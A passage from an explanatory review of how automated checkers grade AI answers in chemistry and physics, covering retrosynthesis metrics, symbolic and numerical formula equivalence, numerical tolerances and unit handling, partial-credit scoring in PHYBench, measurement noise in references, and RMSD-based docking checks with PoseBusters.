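A reaction predictor can check a proposed set of reactants by predicting their product. The proposal passes if the predicted product is the target, and round-trip accuracy is the share of proposals that pass. Narayanan and colleagues used this check for ether0's retrosynthesis problems. In the amide example, it can accept the chloride, the acid and even the Ritter reaction, provided the predictor covers them. But it may also reject a reaction that works or accept one that does not.

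It is unclear how often this happens. Sadowski, Radusinović and colleagues (2025) write in *Trustworthy Retrosynthesis* that there are no exhaustive data on how many proposals that pass or fail the round trip are chemically plausible. The choice of measure can also change which model looks better. In *An exploration of dataset bias in single-step retrosynthesis prediction*, training on more diverse reactions raised top-5 round-trip accuracy but lowered top-10 accuracy.

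ChemCensor, a checker by Zagribelnyy and colleagues, instead looks for precedents. It identifies the atoms and bonds that change in a proposed reaction and the other functional groups that have to survive it. It then searches US patents from 1976 to 2016 for reactions with the same changes and for evidence that those groups tolerate them. The score runs from 0, for no adequate precedent, to 5, for a precedent that matches a large part of the surrounding structure. For the amide, it would accept either the acid or the chloride if patents contain both kinds of coupling. A reaction type that chemists first reported after 2016 would score 0, however good it is. A high score doesn't prove that a reaction will work either, because a reaction that worked on similar molecules can fail on this one.

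Zagribelnyy and colleagues tested models on USPTO-50K, a set of patent reactions, and on 100 new, computer-generated molecules for which expert chemists had worked out plausible syntheses. Each model gave 15 answers per target, and only the answer with the best ChemCensor score counted. RetroDFM-R, a specialised retrosynthesis model, averaged 4.36 on the patent reactions and 1.53 on the new molecules. Claude 4.5 Opus averaged 3.32 and 1.40. The researchers consider the new set the better test because models may have seen the patent reactions in training. But ChemCensor's precedents come from patents, so sound reactions on unusual molecules may also score lower.

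Insilico's own model, C3LM, scored highest on the new molecules. Insilico trained the top-scoring version on patent reactions and about 6.4 million generated ones, from which it had removed any that ChemCensor scored 0. It then trained the model further with ChemCensor's score as the reward. This training should raise a model's ChemCensor score, so C3LM's lead is weak evidence that a chemist would prefer its answers.

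The paper by Sadowski and colleagues, from another company, Molecule.one, relies on chemists for the final verdict. Their system, RetroTrim, combines three scores. The first comes from a language model trained on reactions, which rates how probable the reaction is and whether it would happen at the intended site. The second comes from a network trained to tell real reactions from artificial bad ones. The third is the number of similar reactions in a database. RetroTrim keeps a step only if the first two scores clear their thresholds and the database has at least one similar reaction.

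Chemists with PhDs then graded the steps of complete routes for 32 unpublished drug-like targets. They sorted problems into seven kinds, such as unstable compounds or reactions at the wrong site, and rated their severity. Each route took the grade of its worst step. RetroTrim was the only system tested with no steps labelled "nonsense", and it found flawless routes for the most targets. But the sample is small, and finding no failures in 32 targets is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 9%. Expert grading is also slow. Molecule.one reports that its chemists have rated just over 4,500 reactions.

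XtalPi's figures show how much a headline score can depend on the version of an evaluation. The test has 350 industrial targets with expert-checked references. Zhou and colleagues report that SureRoute's first answer matches the reference for 74.3% of them, at least 2.2 times the rate of any other model tested. The *SureRoute technical report* (2026), another version of the same work, gives 51.7% and a ratio of at least 1.7. These ratios imply that the best competitor scored about 34% and 30%, so its score changed much less than SureRoute's. SureRoute ranks an answer first when it finds a published reaction for the exact target, so some of its matches may come from looking up the answer.

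Zhou and colleagues argue that checking answers against a reference misses a serious kind of error. A proposed reaction can look sensible and still fail because the molecule has a second site that reacts just as easily. A model can match the reference with one answer and still rank such failures close behind it. Zhou and colleagues report that 4.6% of first answers were unreliable in both versions. But SureRoute uses its own fault detector to rank its answers, so it will naturally put few faults that the detector can find in first place.

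Insilico, Molecule.one and XtalPi all sell software or services that use this kind of technology, and each company's paper presents both a way of checking reactions and a system that does well on it. For this reason, Morgunov and Batista (2025), in *Procrustean Bed for AI-Driven Retrosynthesis*, recommend separating research on evaluation from research on new methods. They disclose that Morgunov is the main author of DirectMultiStep, one of the planners they compare, so their own work does not fully separate the two.

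### When is a whole route solved?

A practical synthesis usually takes several steps. Planning software works backwards from the target until every remaining compound is on a list of purchasable chemicals, called the stock. The solve rate is the share of targets for which the software finds a route to the stock. This measure accepts any new route, but it does not check whether the reactions work, so a difficult target can count as solved because of one impossible step.

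*Models Matter* (2023) found no direct relationship in general between a model's accuracy on single steps and its success at finding routes. *Evaluating Molecule Synthesizability via Retrosynthetic Planning and Reaction Prediction* (2024) noted that reported solve rates for planners were above 99%, while single-step models had top-5 accuracies below 80%. Errors also compound along a route. If each step had an independent 90% chance of working, a six-step route would work only 53% of the time.

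Morgunov and Batista converted the output of the main open-source planners to one format and gave them all the same stock of 313,458 compounds. On a standard set of 190 difficult targets, a planner called Retro\* had the best solve rate, 73.2%, but it reproduced the reference route for only 10.0% of the targets. A route can differ from the reference and still be good, so they inspected individual routes. One "solved" route depends on a step that combines seven reactants at once. In others, a chlorophenyl group appears with no source, or tartaric acid serves as the source of a propargyl group, which is chemically implausible. They show six such routes, which is enough to prove that some bad routes count as solved but not to estimate how often this happens.

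The seven-reactant step also appears in the benchmark's reference route, so scoring routes by whether they match the reference would reward it too. A newer planner that avoided this step found no complete route and counted as a failure.

Three groups have run Retro\* on these 190 targets and applied a second check to the routes it found:

| Evaluation | Solve rate | Second check | Targets that pass it |
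| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morgunov and Batista | 73.2% | Same route as the reference | 10.0% |
| Shi and Zhuo | 90.5% | A reaction predictor recovers the product of every step | 30.5% |
| Xie and colleagues | 85.8% | Audit by a language model | 73.7% |

The figures in the middle row come from *Verification-Guided Retrosynthesis* (Shi and Zhuo, 2026). Their predictor gives five possible products for each step, and the step passes if any of them matches the intended product, ignoring stereochemistry. Even with this lenient rule, only about a third of the solved targets passed, while the language-model audit passed about six in seven. The groups did not use identical stocks and settings, so the routes differ as well as the checks, but it would still be unwise to treat the two checks as interchangeable.

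One planner's solve rates vary by 17 points. Differences in stock, the list of purchasable compounds, are a likely reason, because a planner with a larger stock can stop sooner. Xie and colleagues used a stock of more than 10 million molecules, over 30 times as many as Morgunov and Batista used. Across the field, stock sizes differ by a factor of more than 1,000.

The audit by Xie and colleagues has two stages. Software first rejects routes that it can't parse or that never produce the target. The language model Claude Opus 5 then judges each step of the remaining routes. If it rejects any step, the same model has to argue in a fresh session that the step could work, and the route passes if the argument succeeds. Only failed routes get this second review, so it can correct false negatives but not false positives. A researcher trained in synthetic chemistry agreed with the audit on 57 of 59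 routes, but these covered only six targets, and the researcher could see the automatic verdicts, which makes agreement more likely.

On 30 recently approved drugs, Retro\* found routes for 86.7% but passed the audit for only 53.3%. Codex, a general-purpose language model agent, and the ReTRACE system with GPT-6.2 Astra both gave a route for every drug, so their solve rates were equal. But Codex passed the audit for only 30.0% of the drugs, while ReTRACE's first choice passed for 96.7%.

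### Why keep exact match?

The argument for checking against the recorded reaction is that somebody has carried it out. Tran and colleagues accept that one target can have many good sets of reactants, but argue that only the recorded ones have experimental evidence behind them. Every looser measure gives credit based on a resemblance, a prediction or an opinion. Replacing one leaving group with another may turn a fast reaction into one that does not happen, as with acetone in the table above. Tran and colleagues regard both round-trip accuracy and ChemCensor as coarse approximations of what would work in a laboratory.

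Laboratory work supports this caution. Chemists used ReTRACE's proposals to make two new compounds, but changed both routes first. For one compound, they protected an acid group that would have interfered with a later step and moved a difficult coupling to the start of the route.

Exact match therefore produces few false positives, apart from those caused by faulty records, and many false negatives. The false negatives matter more because they probably affect models unequally. A model that imitates patent chemistry loses less credit than one that proposes good alternatives. The problem also grows with the length of the route. On one of Morgunov and Batista's benchmarks, the top-10 match rate of the planner AiZynthFinder fell from 75% for two-step references to 15% for five-step ones. The match rate doesn't distinguish between planning long routes badly and finding different routes that would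 work.

Some researchers still check against experimental results but store more accepted answers. Morgunov and Batista accept the reference route and any shortened version of it that starts from a purchasable intermediate, since a chemist who can buy the intermediate has no reason to make it. In *Reinforced Reasoning for End-to-End Retrosynthetic Planning*, Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2026) compare a route's starting materials with several accepted sets to calculate a training reward. A complete match with any set gets the most credit, and a partial match gets some. The reward penalises invalid SMILES strings and unnecessarily long routes, but it doesn't check whether the steps in between would work. Neither approach can recognise an entirely new route.

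Exact match is a reasonable way to compare similar models on one dataset if the paper states how it treats reagents and stereochemistry. It is a poor estimate of how many answers a chemist could use, and is usually too low. A solve rate is usually too high, so a paper that reports one should also report a check on the steps.

### Do chemists agree with a rule-based checker?

For a retrosynthesis question, ChemCoTBench-V2 checks intermediate steps such as the type of reaction and the bond to break. To test the checker, Guo and colleagues sampled 300 reasoning traces, asked three expert chemists to label each step correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and used the majority label. The checker agreed with the majority on 87.4% of the steps, and the chemists agreed with one another on 90.1%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.74 for the checker and 0.79 between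 chemists.

The two percentages understate the gap between the checker and a chemist, because one measures the checker's agreement with the majority of chemists and the other measures agreement between individual chemists. If 90.1% is the average for pairs of chemists, a single chemist would agree with the majority about 95% of the time, partly because their own vote helps decide the majority. So the checker does well, but not quite as well as another chemist would.

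It disagreed with the chemists mostly on retrosynthesis, ranking reaction conditions, and molecular optimisation, where several paths can be valid. Agreement on those tasks must therefore be below the 87.4% average, though Guo and colleagues do not give separate figures.

The task of ranking reaction conditions also shows that passing a check without a reference may establish little. Models must choose which of three sets of conditions would give a reaction's highest yield. On average, 99.4% of their reasoning traces passed the rules that need no reference, but only 11.6% matched the reference steps. Some of the mismatches may be valid alternatives, but the models' final answers were right only about 35% of the time, barely better than guessing at random.

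## How do checkers decide that two formulas or numbers are equal?

A calculation usually has one correct result, unlike a synthesis problem, where several routes to the target molecule can be good. Every correct answer for the tension in a rope, for example, equals the reference answer. It may be written quite differently, so the checker has to determine whether the two expressions are equal.

### Subtract and simplify

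Many rule-based checkers of formulas use SymPy, an algebra library for the programming language Python. SymPy's ordinary equality test compares how two expressions are built, so it treats (*x* + 1)² and *x*² + 2*x* + 1 as different. To test whether they have the same value, SymPy's tutorial recommends subtracting one from the other and simplifying:

(*x* + 1)² − (*x*² + 2*x* + 1) = *x*² + 2*x* + 1 − *x*² − 2*x* − 1 = 0.

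*Putnam-AXIOM* (2025), a benchmark of university competition mathematics, describes the whole procedure. The checker first removes the box around the final answer, deletes units and stray words, and expands abbreviations in LaTeX, the typesetting language in which models usually write formulas. SymPy then parses both strings and simplifies their difference. The answer counts as correct if the result is zero, and as wrong if SymPy can't parse a string or runs out of time.

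Checking whether the difference between two formulas simplifies to zero produces very few false positives, because that result is close to a proof that they are equal. But the simplifier can fail to reach zero even when the formulas are equal. Daniel Richardson proved in 1968 that no procedure can decide equality for all formulas built from elementary functions. SymPy does well on common expressions, but because its errors are mostly correct answers that it rejects, some benchmarks check rejected answers again. *Evaluating SageMath-Augmented LLM Agents for Computational and Experimental Mathematics* (2026) sends them to three language models and accepts an answer if at least two of them do. This can recover correct answers, but it can also accept wrong ones that the algebraic check had rejected.

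Checkers can fail while parsing an answer, before they do any algebra. In one example from *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the reference answer was −4*n*i, with the imaginary unit in upright type, and the model wrote −4*in*, with it in italics. SymPy did not recognise them as equal. The paper attributes this to both the typeface and the order of the symbols, but order shouldn't matter to an algebra system, so the typeface is the more likely cause. SymPy also rejected a correct probability density. The paper again attributes this to the order of the terms, but both answers also had conditions such as "*u* > 0" after the formula, which could have caused a parsing error.

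### Put in numbers instead

A checker can also evaluate both formulas at many points and see whether the values agree. *ERBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs that recover equations from data, does this at 1,000 random points, with each variable between −100 and 100. To compare this numerical test with a symbolic one, its developers rewrote known physics formulas in equivalent forms and made wrong versions by replacing one variable *x* with *x* + 1. Both tests classified every pair correctly. The numerical test took 0.03 seconds on average and the symbolic test took 2.55 seconds, so the benchmark uses the numerical test.

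The wrong formulas in that comparison were easy to catch, because adding 1 to a variable usually changes the result a lot. Other wrong formulas are much closer to the right one. The relativistic momentum of a particle is *mv*/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), and the classical formula is *mv*. The two differ by less than one part in 10<sup>13</sup> at speeds of up to 100 metres per second, with *c* fixed at the speed of light. A numerical checker that only tried such speeds would accept the classical formula as the answer to a question about relativity.

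*ERBench* describes the numerical test as free of false negatives, which is true only if the computer's arithmetic is exact. Relativistic kinetic energy is *mc*²(γ − 1), where γ = 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²). At 100 metres per second, γ is about 1.000000000000056, so a computer that stores 16 digits keeps only two or three meaningful digits after subtracting 1. The equivalent form *mv*²γ²/(γ + 1) avoids that subtraction and stays precise. The two computed values can differ in the third digit, and a strict checker would then reject one form when the other is the reference.

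*ERBench* also accepts a formula that differs from the reference by a constant factor or a constant offset. This suits its purpose of testing whether a program has found the form of a law. A physics benchmark could not use the same rule, because it would then accept *mg* as the answer when the tension is 2*mg*.

### What the formula leaves out

Even a perfect simplifier can fail to match two equivalent formulas if one uses a symbol defined only in the model's working. Suppose the reference for the top speed of a mass on a spring is *A*√(*k*/*m*), and a model defines ω = √(*k*/*m*) in its working and answers *A*ω. The difference does not simplify to zero, because the checker has no definition of ω. Something similar may have happened with a question about a diver slowing down in water. The model wrote the equation of motion as *m* d*V*/d*t* = −*bV*², and the reference had *m* d²*x*/d*t*² =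 −*b*(d*x*/d*t*)². These are the same equation if *V* is d*x*/d*t*. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* reports that the benchmark's checker gave the four-part answer a score of zero, but does not identify which part caused the failure.

Checkers can also misread single letters. In SymPy's plain-text notation, `E` means the number 2.718… unless the programmer declares it as a variable. Without that declaration, an energy *E* becomes a constant, and ln *E* becomes 1.

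Some simplifications are valid only for certain values. For example, √(*x*²) equals *x* only if *x* is not negative. *PHYBench* (Qiu, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 500 physics problems, speeds up the algebra by assuming that every symbol is positive. This is safe for a mass or a length, but if *x* is a displacement or an electric charge, which can be negative, the checker may accept *x* when the right answer is its absolute value.

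Sign conventions are harder to handle. One question asks for the force between the ends of a polymer chain with *n* links of length *ℓ*. The reference is 3*E*₀*x*/(*nℓ*)², where *E*₀ is the chain's kinetic energy at zero extension and *x* is the distance between the ends. A model gave −3*E*₀*x*/(*n*²*ℓ*²) for small *x* and explained that the minus sign meant attraction. Subtracting the response from the reference leaves 6*E*₀*x*/(*n*²*ℓ*²) instead of zero. The response was originally marked incorrect, but a physicist later judged the two answers to be the same. A checker that ignored the overall sign would have accepted the response, but it would also accept an answer in which the force pushes the ends apart.

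### How close is close enough?

When the answers are decimal numbers, testing for exact equality is too strict, because computers and people both round. A checker instead allows a tolerance. Call the answer *a* and the reference *r*. An absolute tolerance ε accepts the answer if

|*a* − *r*| ≤ ε,

and a relative tolerance δ accepts it if

|*a* − *r*| ≤ δ × |*r*|.

If the reference answer is 250, an absolute tolerance of 0.5 accepts anything from 249.5 to 250.5, and a relative tolerance of 1% accepts 247.5 to 252.5. If the reference answer is 0.02, the same absolute tolerance accepts −0.48 to 0.52, which is useless, while the relative one accepts 0.0198 to 0.0202. Relative tolerance is usually better for scientific quantities because they vary so much in size. But it fails when the reference answer is zero, because the permitted difference is then zero, and an answer of 10<sup>−15</sup> left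 over from rounding would be marked wrong.

Python's `isclose` function combines the two. It accepts *a* and *r* as equal if

|*a* − *r*| ≤ max(δ × max(|*a*|, |*r*|), ε).

Python's default relative tolerance δ is 10<sup>−9</sup> and its default absolute tolerance ε is 0, so the programmer has to set an absolute tolerance for comparisons near zero. An absolute tolerance that works in mathematics can be far too large in science. HKUST NLP's *(Math) Evalution*, a toolkit for checking mathematical answers, defaults to a relative tolerance of 10<sup>−9</sup> and an absolute tolerance of 10<sup>−8</sup>. If a checker used those values in Python's formula and a question asked for the radius of a hydrogen atom in metres, about 5.3 × 10<sup>−11</sup>, the checker would accept zero or an answer ten times too large.

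### Rounding and percentages

Rounding a number to *n* significant figures can change it by up to 5 × 10<sup>−*n*</sup> of its value, or 0.5% for the three figures usual in physics exercises. With a relative tolerance of 0.01%, a correct answer needs five figures to guarantee that it passes. In the diving problem, the speed falls to a tenth at a depth of (5/2) ln 10 metres, or 5.7565. The model answered 5.76, which is off by 0.06%. A checker with a tolerance of 0.01% would reject this if it calculated the exact expression, even though the reference solution also rounds to 5.76. A tolerance of 1% would accept 5.76, but also 5.70.

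Some checkers round both numbers to a fixed number of decimal places and check whether the results are identical. This can reject two close numbers and accept two that are further apart. With two decimal places, 2.344 and 2.346 don't match because they become 2.34 and 2.35, but 2.346 and 2.354 match because both become 2.35. Very small numbers can match even when one is several times the other, since 0.0012 and 0.0049 both become 0.00.

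A decimal can equal a fraction exactly, without rounding. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, the reference was 448/15625 and the model answered 0.028672. The paper's rule-based checker rejected the answer because it wasn't written as a fraction. The two values are exactly equal, so a numerical test would have accepted the answer even with no tolerance.

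Percentages need their own rule because a yield of 45% can also be written as 0.45. *Math Verify*, an open-source checker from the company Hugging Face, converts 10% to 0.1 before comparing. Some other checking code is cruder and accepts a number if it matches the reference, 100 times the reference, or a hundredth of it. This handles a missing percent sign, but it also accepts a wrong answer from someone who forgot to convert centimetres to metres, because that answer is off by a factor of exactly 100.

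### What if the model forgets to convert the units?

Chemists give energies in kilocalories or kilojoules per mole, and 1 kilocalorie is 4.184 kilojoules. A reference answer of 50 kcal/mol is therefore equal to 50 × 4.184 = 209.2 kJ/mol. The table contrasts a checker that compares only the numbers with one that converts units first.

| Response | Is it correct? | Numbers only | Units converted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
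| 209.2 kJ/mol | Yes | Rejects | Accepts |
| 50 kJ/mol | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| 50 | Only if the question asks for kcal/mol | Accepts | Needs the unit from the question |

A model would write the second response if it did the calculation in kilocalories and didn't convert the result. The response is wrong by more than a factor of four, but a checker that ignores units gives it full marks. *Math Verify* reads "10 cm" as 10, and *Putnam-AXIOM* also deletes units. This is mostly harmless in mathematics, where units rarely matter, but in science they are part of the answer.

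Converting units works only if the checker's tolerance allows for the precision of the conversion factor. Engineers sometimes use a slightly different calorie, which makes 1 kilocalorie equal to 4.1868 kilojoules. A model that used this factor would answer 209.34, which is 0.07% above the reference and outside a tolerance of 0.01%.

*CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) trained a language-model checker to call a Python interpreter and a unit converter when it needs them. When it used a tool, 76% of its verdicts were right after the first stage of training. Further training raised this to 90%. So even if the tool converts units correctly, the verdict still depends on the model calling it properly and reading the result correctly.

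### What happens when only the spelling changes?

Measuring how often a checker rejects correct answers is hard because someone first has to establish which answers are correct. Xin's rewrites of reference answers avoid this problem. Adding a line break can't make a correct answer wrong, so any rejection is a false negative. Other rewrites change the meaning, for example by adding 1 to the number, and a checker that accepts one of these has made a false positive error. Because nobody has to label the answers, the size of the test is limited only by computing power.

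Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 mathematical answers. About 3,000 came from existing datasets, and the other 2,000 were synthetic, because some forms, such as sets and intervals, are rare in those datasets. Xin then ran four checker configurations on the results, which gave 307,420 verdicts. Xin counted a rejection as an error only if the checker is meant to handle that form of answer, which the paper calls being "in contract". The table shows the results for equivalent rewrites that are in contract.

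| Checker | Equivalent rewrites | Accepted | No verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| String normaliser from DeepSeek-Math | 28,570 | 95.2% | 0% |
| Cascade of string, numerical and symbolic tests | 31,266 | 87.3% | 12.7% |
| *Math Verify*, LaTeX setting (the default) | 31,266 | 79.9% | 0% |
| *Math Verify*, plain-expression setting | 22,953 | 53.8% | 0% |

The lowest and highest rates differ by about 41 percentage points. Both *Math Verify* rows come from the same software. Xin describes the inputs as identical, but the second column shows that the rates are based on somewhat different sets of rewrites. Without the synthetic answers, the range narrows to 57.5–88.3%, and the cascade moves slightly ahead of the string normaliser.

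The two *Math Verify* settings disagreed on 49.9% of all the equivalent rewrites. Xin's breakdown suggests that nearly half of these disagreements involve forms that the plain-expression setting isn't meant to handle. The others are still enough to make a large difference to a score, and papers rarely report which setting they used.

In the default setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the in-contract failures. About half of the rewrites changed whitespace or punctuation, and the default setting rejected 37.2% of these, compared with about 3% of the rest. For example, it could accept `\frac{1}{2}` but reject the same fraction with a full stop after it.

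These rates do not measure how often a checker misjudges real answers, because models add full stops and line breaks less often than the test did. The test's answers are also mathematical, but Xin's results for scientific notation matter for science. The default *Math Verify* setting accepted all 326 answers rewritten in that notation, while the plain-expression setting and the string normaliser accepted none. Xin doesn't count these rejections as errors, since neither is meant to read scientific notation. A physics benchmark that used either of them would reject many correct answers.

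### Why 10,001 passes for 10,000

The cascade in Xin's audit had the opposite fault as well. Its numerical test uses a relative tolerance of 10<sup>−4</sup>, or 0.01%. If the reference is a whole number *r* and the answer is *r* + 1, the difference is always 1, but the permitted difference grows with *r*. The answer passes when

1 ≤ 0.0001 × *r*, which means *r* ≥ 10,000.

For a reference of 5,000, the permitted difference is 0.5, so the checker rejects 5,001. For 10,000 it is exactly 1, so 10,001 passes. For a million it is 100. (Python's formula uses the larger of the two numbers, so it would already accept 10,000 for a reference of 9,999.)

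Xin's results fit this arithmetic. The cascade rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers with references below 10,000 and accepted all 206 with larger references. The other three configurations rejected every off-by-one answer. The cascade's overall false-positive rate on this test was 16.0%, but that rate depends only on the share of large references in the test.

Some scientific answers are exact counts. For example, there are 366,319 ways to connect the atoms of the alkane C<sub>20</sub>H<sub>42</sub>, ignoring stereochemistry. A checker with a relative tolerance of 0.01% would accept any whole number within 36 of that. A smaller tolerance would reject the wrong counts, but it would also reject sensibly rounded answers to other questions, so the benchmark has to record whether each reference answer is exact.

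### A correct answer that scored zero

PHYBench gives partial credit for formulas that resemble the reference. Its Expression Edit Distance (EED) score starts with the usual algebra, simplifying both formulas and giving 100 points if they are equal. Otherwise, it turns each formula into a tree. The operations are branching points, and the numbers and variables are the leaves. The program counts the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn the reference tree into the response tree, and divides it by the number of nodes in the reference tree to get *r*. (Removing or adding a large block costs less than removing or adding its parts one by one.) The score is

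60 − 100*r* if *r* is below 0.6, and 0 otherwise.

One of the benchmark's reference answers is 2*mg* + 4*mv*₀²/*l*. Its tree has 13 nodes if each number, variable and operation is one node and a product of several factors counts as one operation. An answer that left out the square on *v*₀ would be two deletions away, so *r* would be 2/13 and the score about 45. But the second term would no longer be a force, so a check of the units would reject the formula. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't include such a check.

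They give partial credit because they think a right-or-wrong score wastes information when most answers are wrong. They estimate that 500 questions with the EED score distinguish between models about as well as 1,500 with simple accuracy. The estimate measures each score's uncertainty relative to its size, so part of the gain comes simply from partial credit raising the averages. It also covers only random variation between questions, not scoring mistakes.

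One such mistake concerns a rope tied around three balls, with a fourth ball of the same weight *P* resting on top. The reference tension is √6·*P*/18. GPT-5.6-Sol answered *P*/(3√6) and scored 0, as the physics audit reports. Multiplying the top and bottom of the model's answer by √6 gives

*P*/(3√6) = √6·*P*/(3 × 6) = √6·*P*/18,

so the two are the same quantity.

A tree distance can produce this result if the program compares the formulas as written. The reference, (√6 × *P*)/18, has six nodes: the division, the product, the root sign, 6, *P* and 18. Turning its tree into that of the response, *P*/(3√6), takes at least four edits, which are deleting *P* and 18 and then inserting *P* and 3 in their new places. Four edits to a six-node tree give an *r* of 0.67, which is over the limit, so the score is 0.

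The simplification step is meant to prevent this, and SymPy normally rewrites *P*/(3√6) as √6·*P*/18, so the failure may have come earlier. PHYBench also gives 0 when the program can't extract or convert an answer, so we can't tell from a 0 which step failed. The audit kept the highest-scoring of five attempts at each question, so all five attempts at this one scored 0. A repeated problem with reading the model's formatting would explain that.

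## How close must a predicted measurement or structure be to count as correct?

Anyone who correctly calculates the rope tension in the four-ball problem should get the same answer. But when the reference is a measurement, such as a solubility, a binding strength or the positions of atoms in a crystal, the checker compares the model's answer with one laboratory's result, which may itself be inaccurate.

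### How often would a perfect answer fail?

Chemists often give solubility as a logarithm, so a difference of 1 means a factor of ten. Suppose a compound's true value is −3, and repeated measurements scatter around it in a normal distribution with a standard deviation σ of 0.5, roughly a factor of three. (This σ is an assumption for the example. Real noise depends on the compound and the method.) The checker accepts an answer within *t* of the recorded value. A model that answers exactly −3 fails if the recorded value is more than *t* away from −3, which has a probability of

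2 × (1 − Φ(*t*/σ)),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *z*. With a tolerance of 0.5, *t*/σ is 1 and Φ(1) is 0.841, so the perfect answer fails 32% of the time.

| Tolerance *t* | Perfect answer fails | Second measurement fails | Answer wrong by a factor of ten passes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 62% | 72% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 48% | 16% |
| 1.0 | 5% | 16% | 50% |

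The third column shows what would happen if another laboratory repeated the measurement and submitted its result as the answer. With a tolerance of 0.5, that answer would fail almost half the time. With a tolerance of 1, most good answers would pass, but so would half of the answers that are wrong by a factor of ten.

Noise in the references also brings models' scores closer together. With exact references and a tolerance of 0.5, a model whose own errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 would score 68% and a perfect model would score 100%. With the noisy references, they would score 52% and 68%.

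Better reference measurements help more than changing the tolerance. The average of four independent measurements has half the noise of one, so the perfect answer would fail less than 5% of the time at a tolerance of 0.5. But averaging does not remove an error that all four measurements share, such as one caused by an impure sample.

### Letting experts set the range

A benchmark can set a separate tolerance for each question. *SciPredict*, by Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, asks models to predict the results of 405 experiments in physics, biology and chemistry, and 28% of the questions require a number. For each of these, an expert sets an accepted range based on the measurement's precision and the experiment's variability. Other experts then check that the range is neither impossibly narrow nor so wide that near-random guesses would pass. An answer is marked correct if it falls inside the range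 and wrong otherwise.

Setting the accepted range case by case suits science better than using one tolerance for everything, but the range still depends on the published result. If the published measurement happened to come out high, the range may be too high as well.

Models scored lowest on the numerical questions, partly because a random number is almost never right, while a random choice among three or four options is right 25–33% of the time. Across all formats, the models scored 14–26% and human experts about 20%. The experts were right about 80% of the time on questions they thought they could answer without doing the experiment, and about 5% on those they thought they couldn't. So the low scores are probably due more to experiments being hard to predict than to narrow accepted ranges, though these figures don't separate out the numerical questions.

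### What do graded scores add?

A pass mark gives a near miss the same score as a wild guess, while graded scores depend on the size of the error. The mean absolute error is the average distance between predictions and references. A fixed error scale converts each distance to a score, for example 1 − |*a* − *r*|/*s*, with a minimum of 0, where *a* is the answer, *r* is the reference and *s* is the smallest error that scores 0. Rank correlation compares the order of the predictions with the order of the measurements, ignoring the size of the errors. It is 1 if the orders agree and −1 if they are opposite.

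The table compares three sets of predictions for five invented compounds, using an error scale *s* of 1. The compounds' measured values are −1, −2.8, −3, −3.2 and −5, which average −3.

| Predictions | Within 0.5 | Within 1.0 | Mean absolute error | Error-scale score | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always −3 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.88 | 0.52 | Undefined |
| Every value 2 too high | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2.00 | 0 | 1 |
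| −1.6, −2.2, −3.6, −3.8, −4.4 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 |

The first row requires no knowledge of any individual compound, yet it scores higher than the third at a tolerance of 0.5 and on the error scale. With a tolerance of 1 or an error scale of 2, the third row would score higher. The third row has the lowest mean absolute error here, but always answering −3 would also get a low error if most of the compounds had values near −3.

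Rank correlation gives the constant answer no credit, but it gives a perfect score to the second row, where every prediction is wrong by a factor of 100. That error may not matter to a chemist who only wants to know which compound to test first. A model can also get a positive correlation from a crude cue such as molecular size, because larger molecules tend to bind proteins more strongly.

Measurement noise limits graded scores as well. With a σ of 0.5, a perfect model would still have a mean absolute error of about 0.40. Its ordinary (Pearson) correlation with the measurements would be about

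√(τ² / (τ² + σ²)),

where τ is the standard deviation of the true values across compounds. That is 0.97 for a varied set with a τ of 2, but only 0.71 for a set of similar compounds with a τ of 0.5. A model can therefore score higher on a more varied dataset without being any better.

The choice of score can change which answer is best. Suppose a model thinks there is a 40% chance that a value is −1, a 30% chance that it is −3 and a 30% chance that it is −5. If any answer within 0.5 of the true value counts as correct, the model's best answer is −1. Answering −3 would minimise the expected absolute error, and answering −2.8 would minimise the expected squared error.

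### One score for training, another for evaluation

The training rewards in the *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* include the error scales and tolerances mentioned earlier. They also include a score for overlap with the reference when the answer is a set, such as a list of sites. The formal evaluation instead uses metrics calculated over a whole dataset, such as correlation.

A practical reason for the difference is that a correlation cannot be computed from a single answer. The training algorithm samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. If every answer falls outside a tolerance, they all get 0 and the algorithm learns nothing from that question. A reward based on the size of the error can still be higher for an answer that is off by 0.6 than for one that is off by 0.9.

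But training on an error scale can also lead a model to answer with typical values when it is uncertain, as in the first row of the table. Measuring correlation would reveal this, so it helps to evaluate the model with a different score from the one used in training.

### The two-ångström rule

Docking software predicts how a small molecule, called a ligand, sits in a protein. The usual check measures the distance *d* between each ligand atom's predicted and measured positions, and combines the *N* distances into a root-mean-square deviation:

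RMSD = √((*d*₁² + … + *d*<sub>*N*</sub>²)/*N*).

A prediction counts as correct if its RMSD is below 2 ångströms (Å). For comparison, a single bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.

Because RMSD is an average, an impossible structure can still have a low RMSD. If 24 atoms of a 25-atom ligand are in exactly the right place and the last is 9 Å away, the RMSD is √(81/25), or 1.8 Å, so the prediction passes even though it has a bond several times too long.

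*PoseBusters* (Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane, 2023) added tests of physical validity. The software checks that the ligand is still the same molecule, with the same stereochemistry. It allows bond lengths and angles to fall up to 25% outside their expected limits, and requires aromatic rings to be flat to within 0.25 Å. It also rejects a ligand that overlaps the protein too much, or whose calculated energy is more than 100 times the average for 50 computer-generated shapes of the same molecule. These limits are deliberately loose so that nearly all measured structures pass. Passing rules out gross errors but does not show that a prediction is good.

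They compared five deep-learning methods with two older programs, Gold and AutoDock Vina. On the Astex Diverse set, a common benchmark, the deep-learning method DiffDock ranked first when judged by RMSD alone, but Gold and Vina ranked first when predictions also had to be physically valid. On 308 newer complexes that the deep-learning methods had not trained on, Gold and Vina ranked first with or without the validity requirement, so the rankings also depended on how familiar the test cases were. The comparison somewhat favoured the older programs because they searched a region around the known binding site, while DiffDock searched the whole protein.

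### Has the docking result held up?

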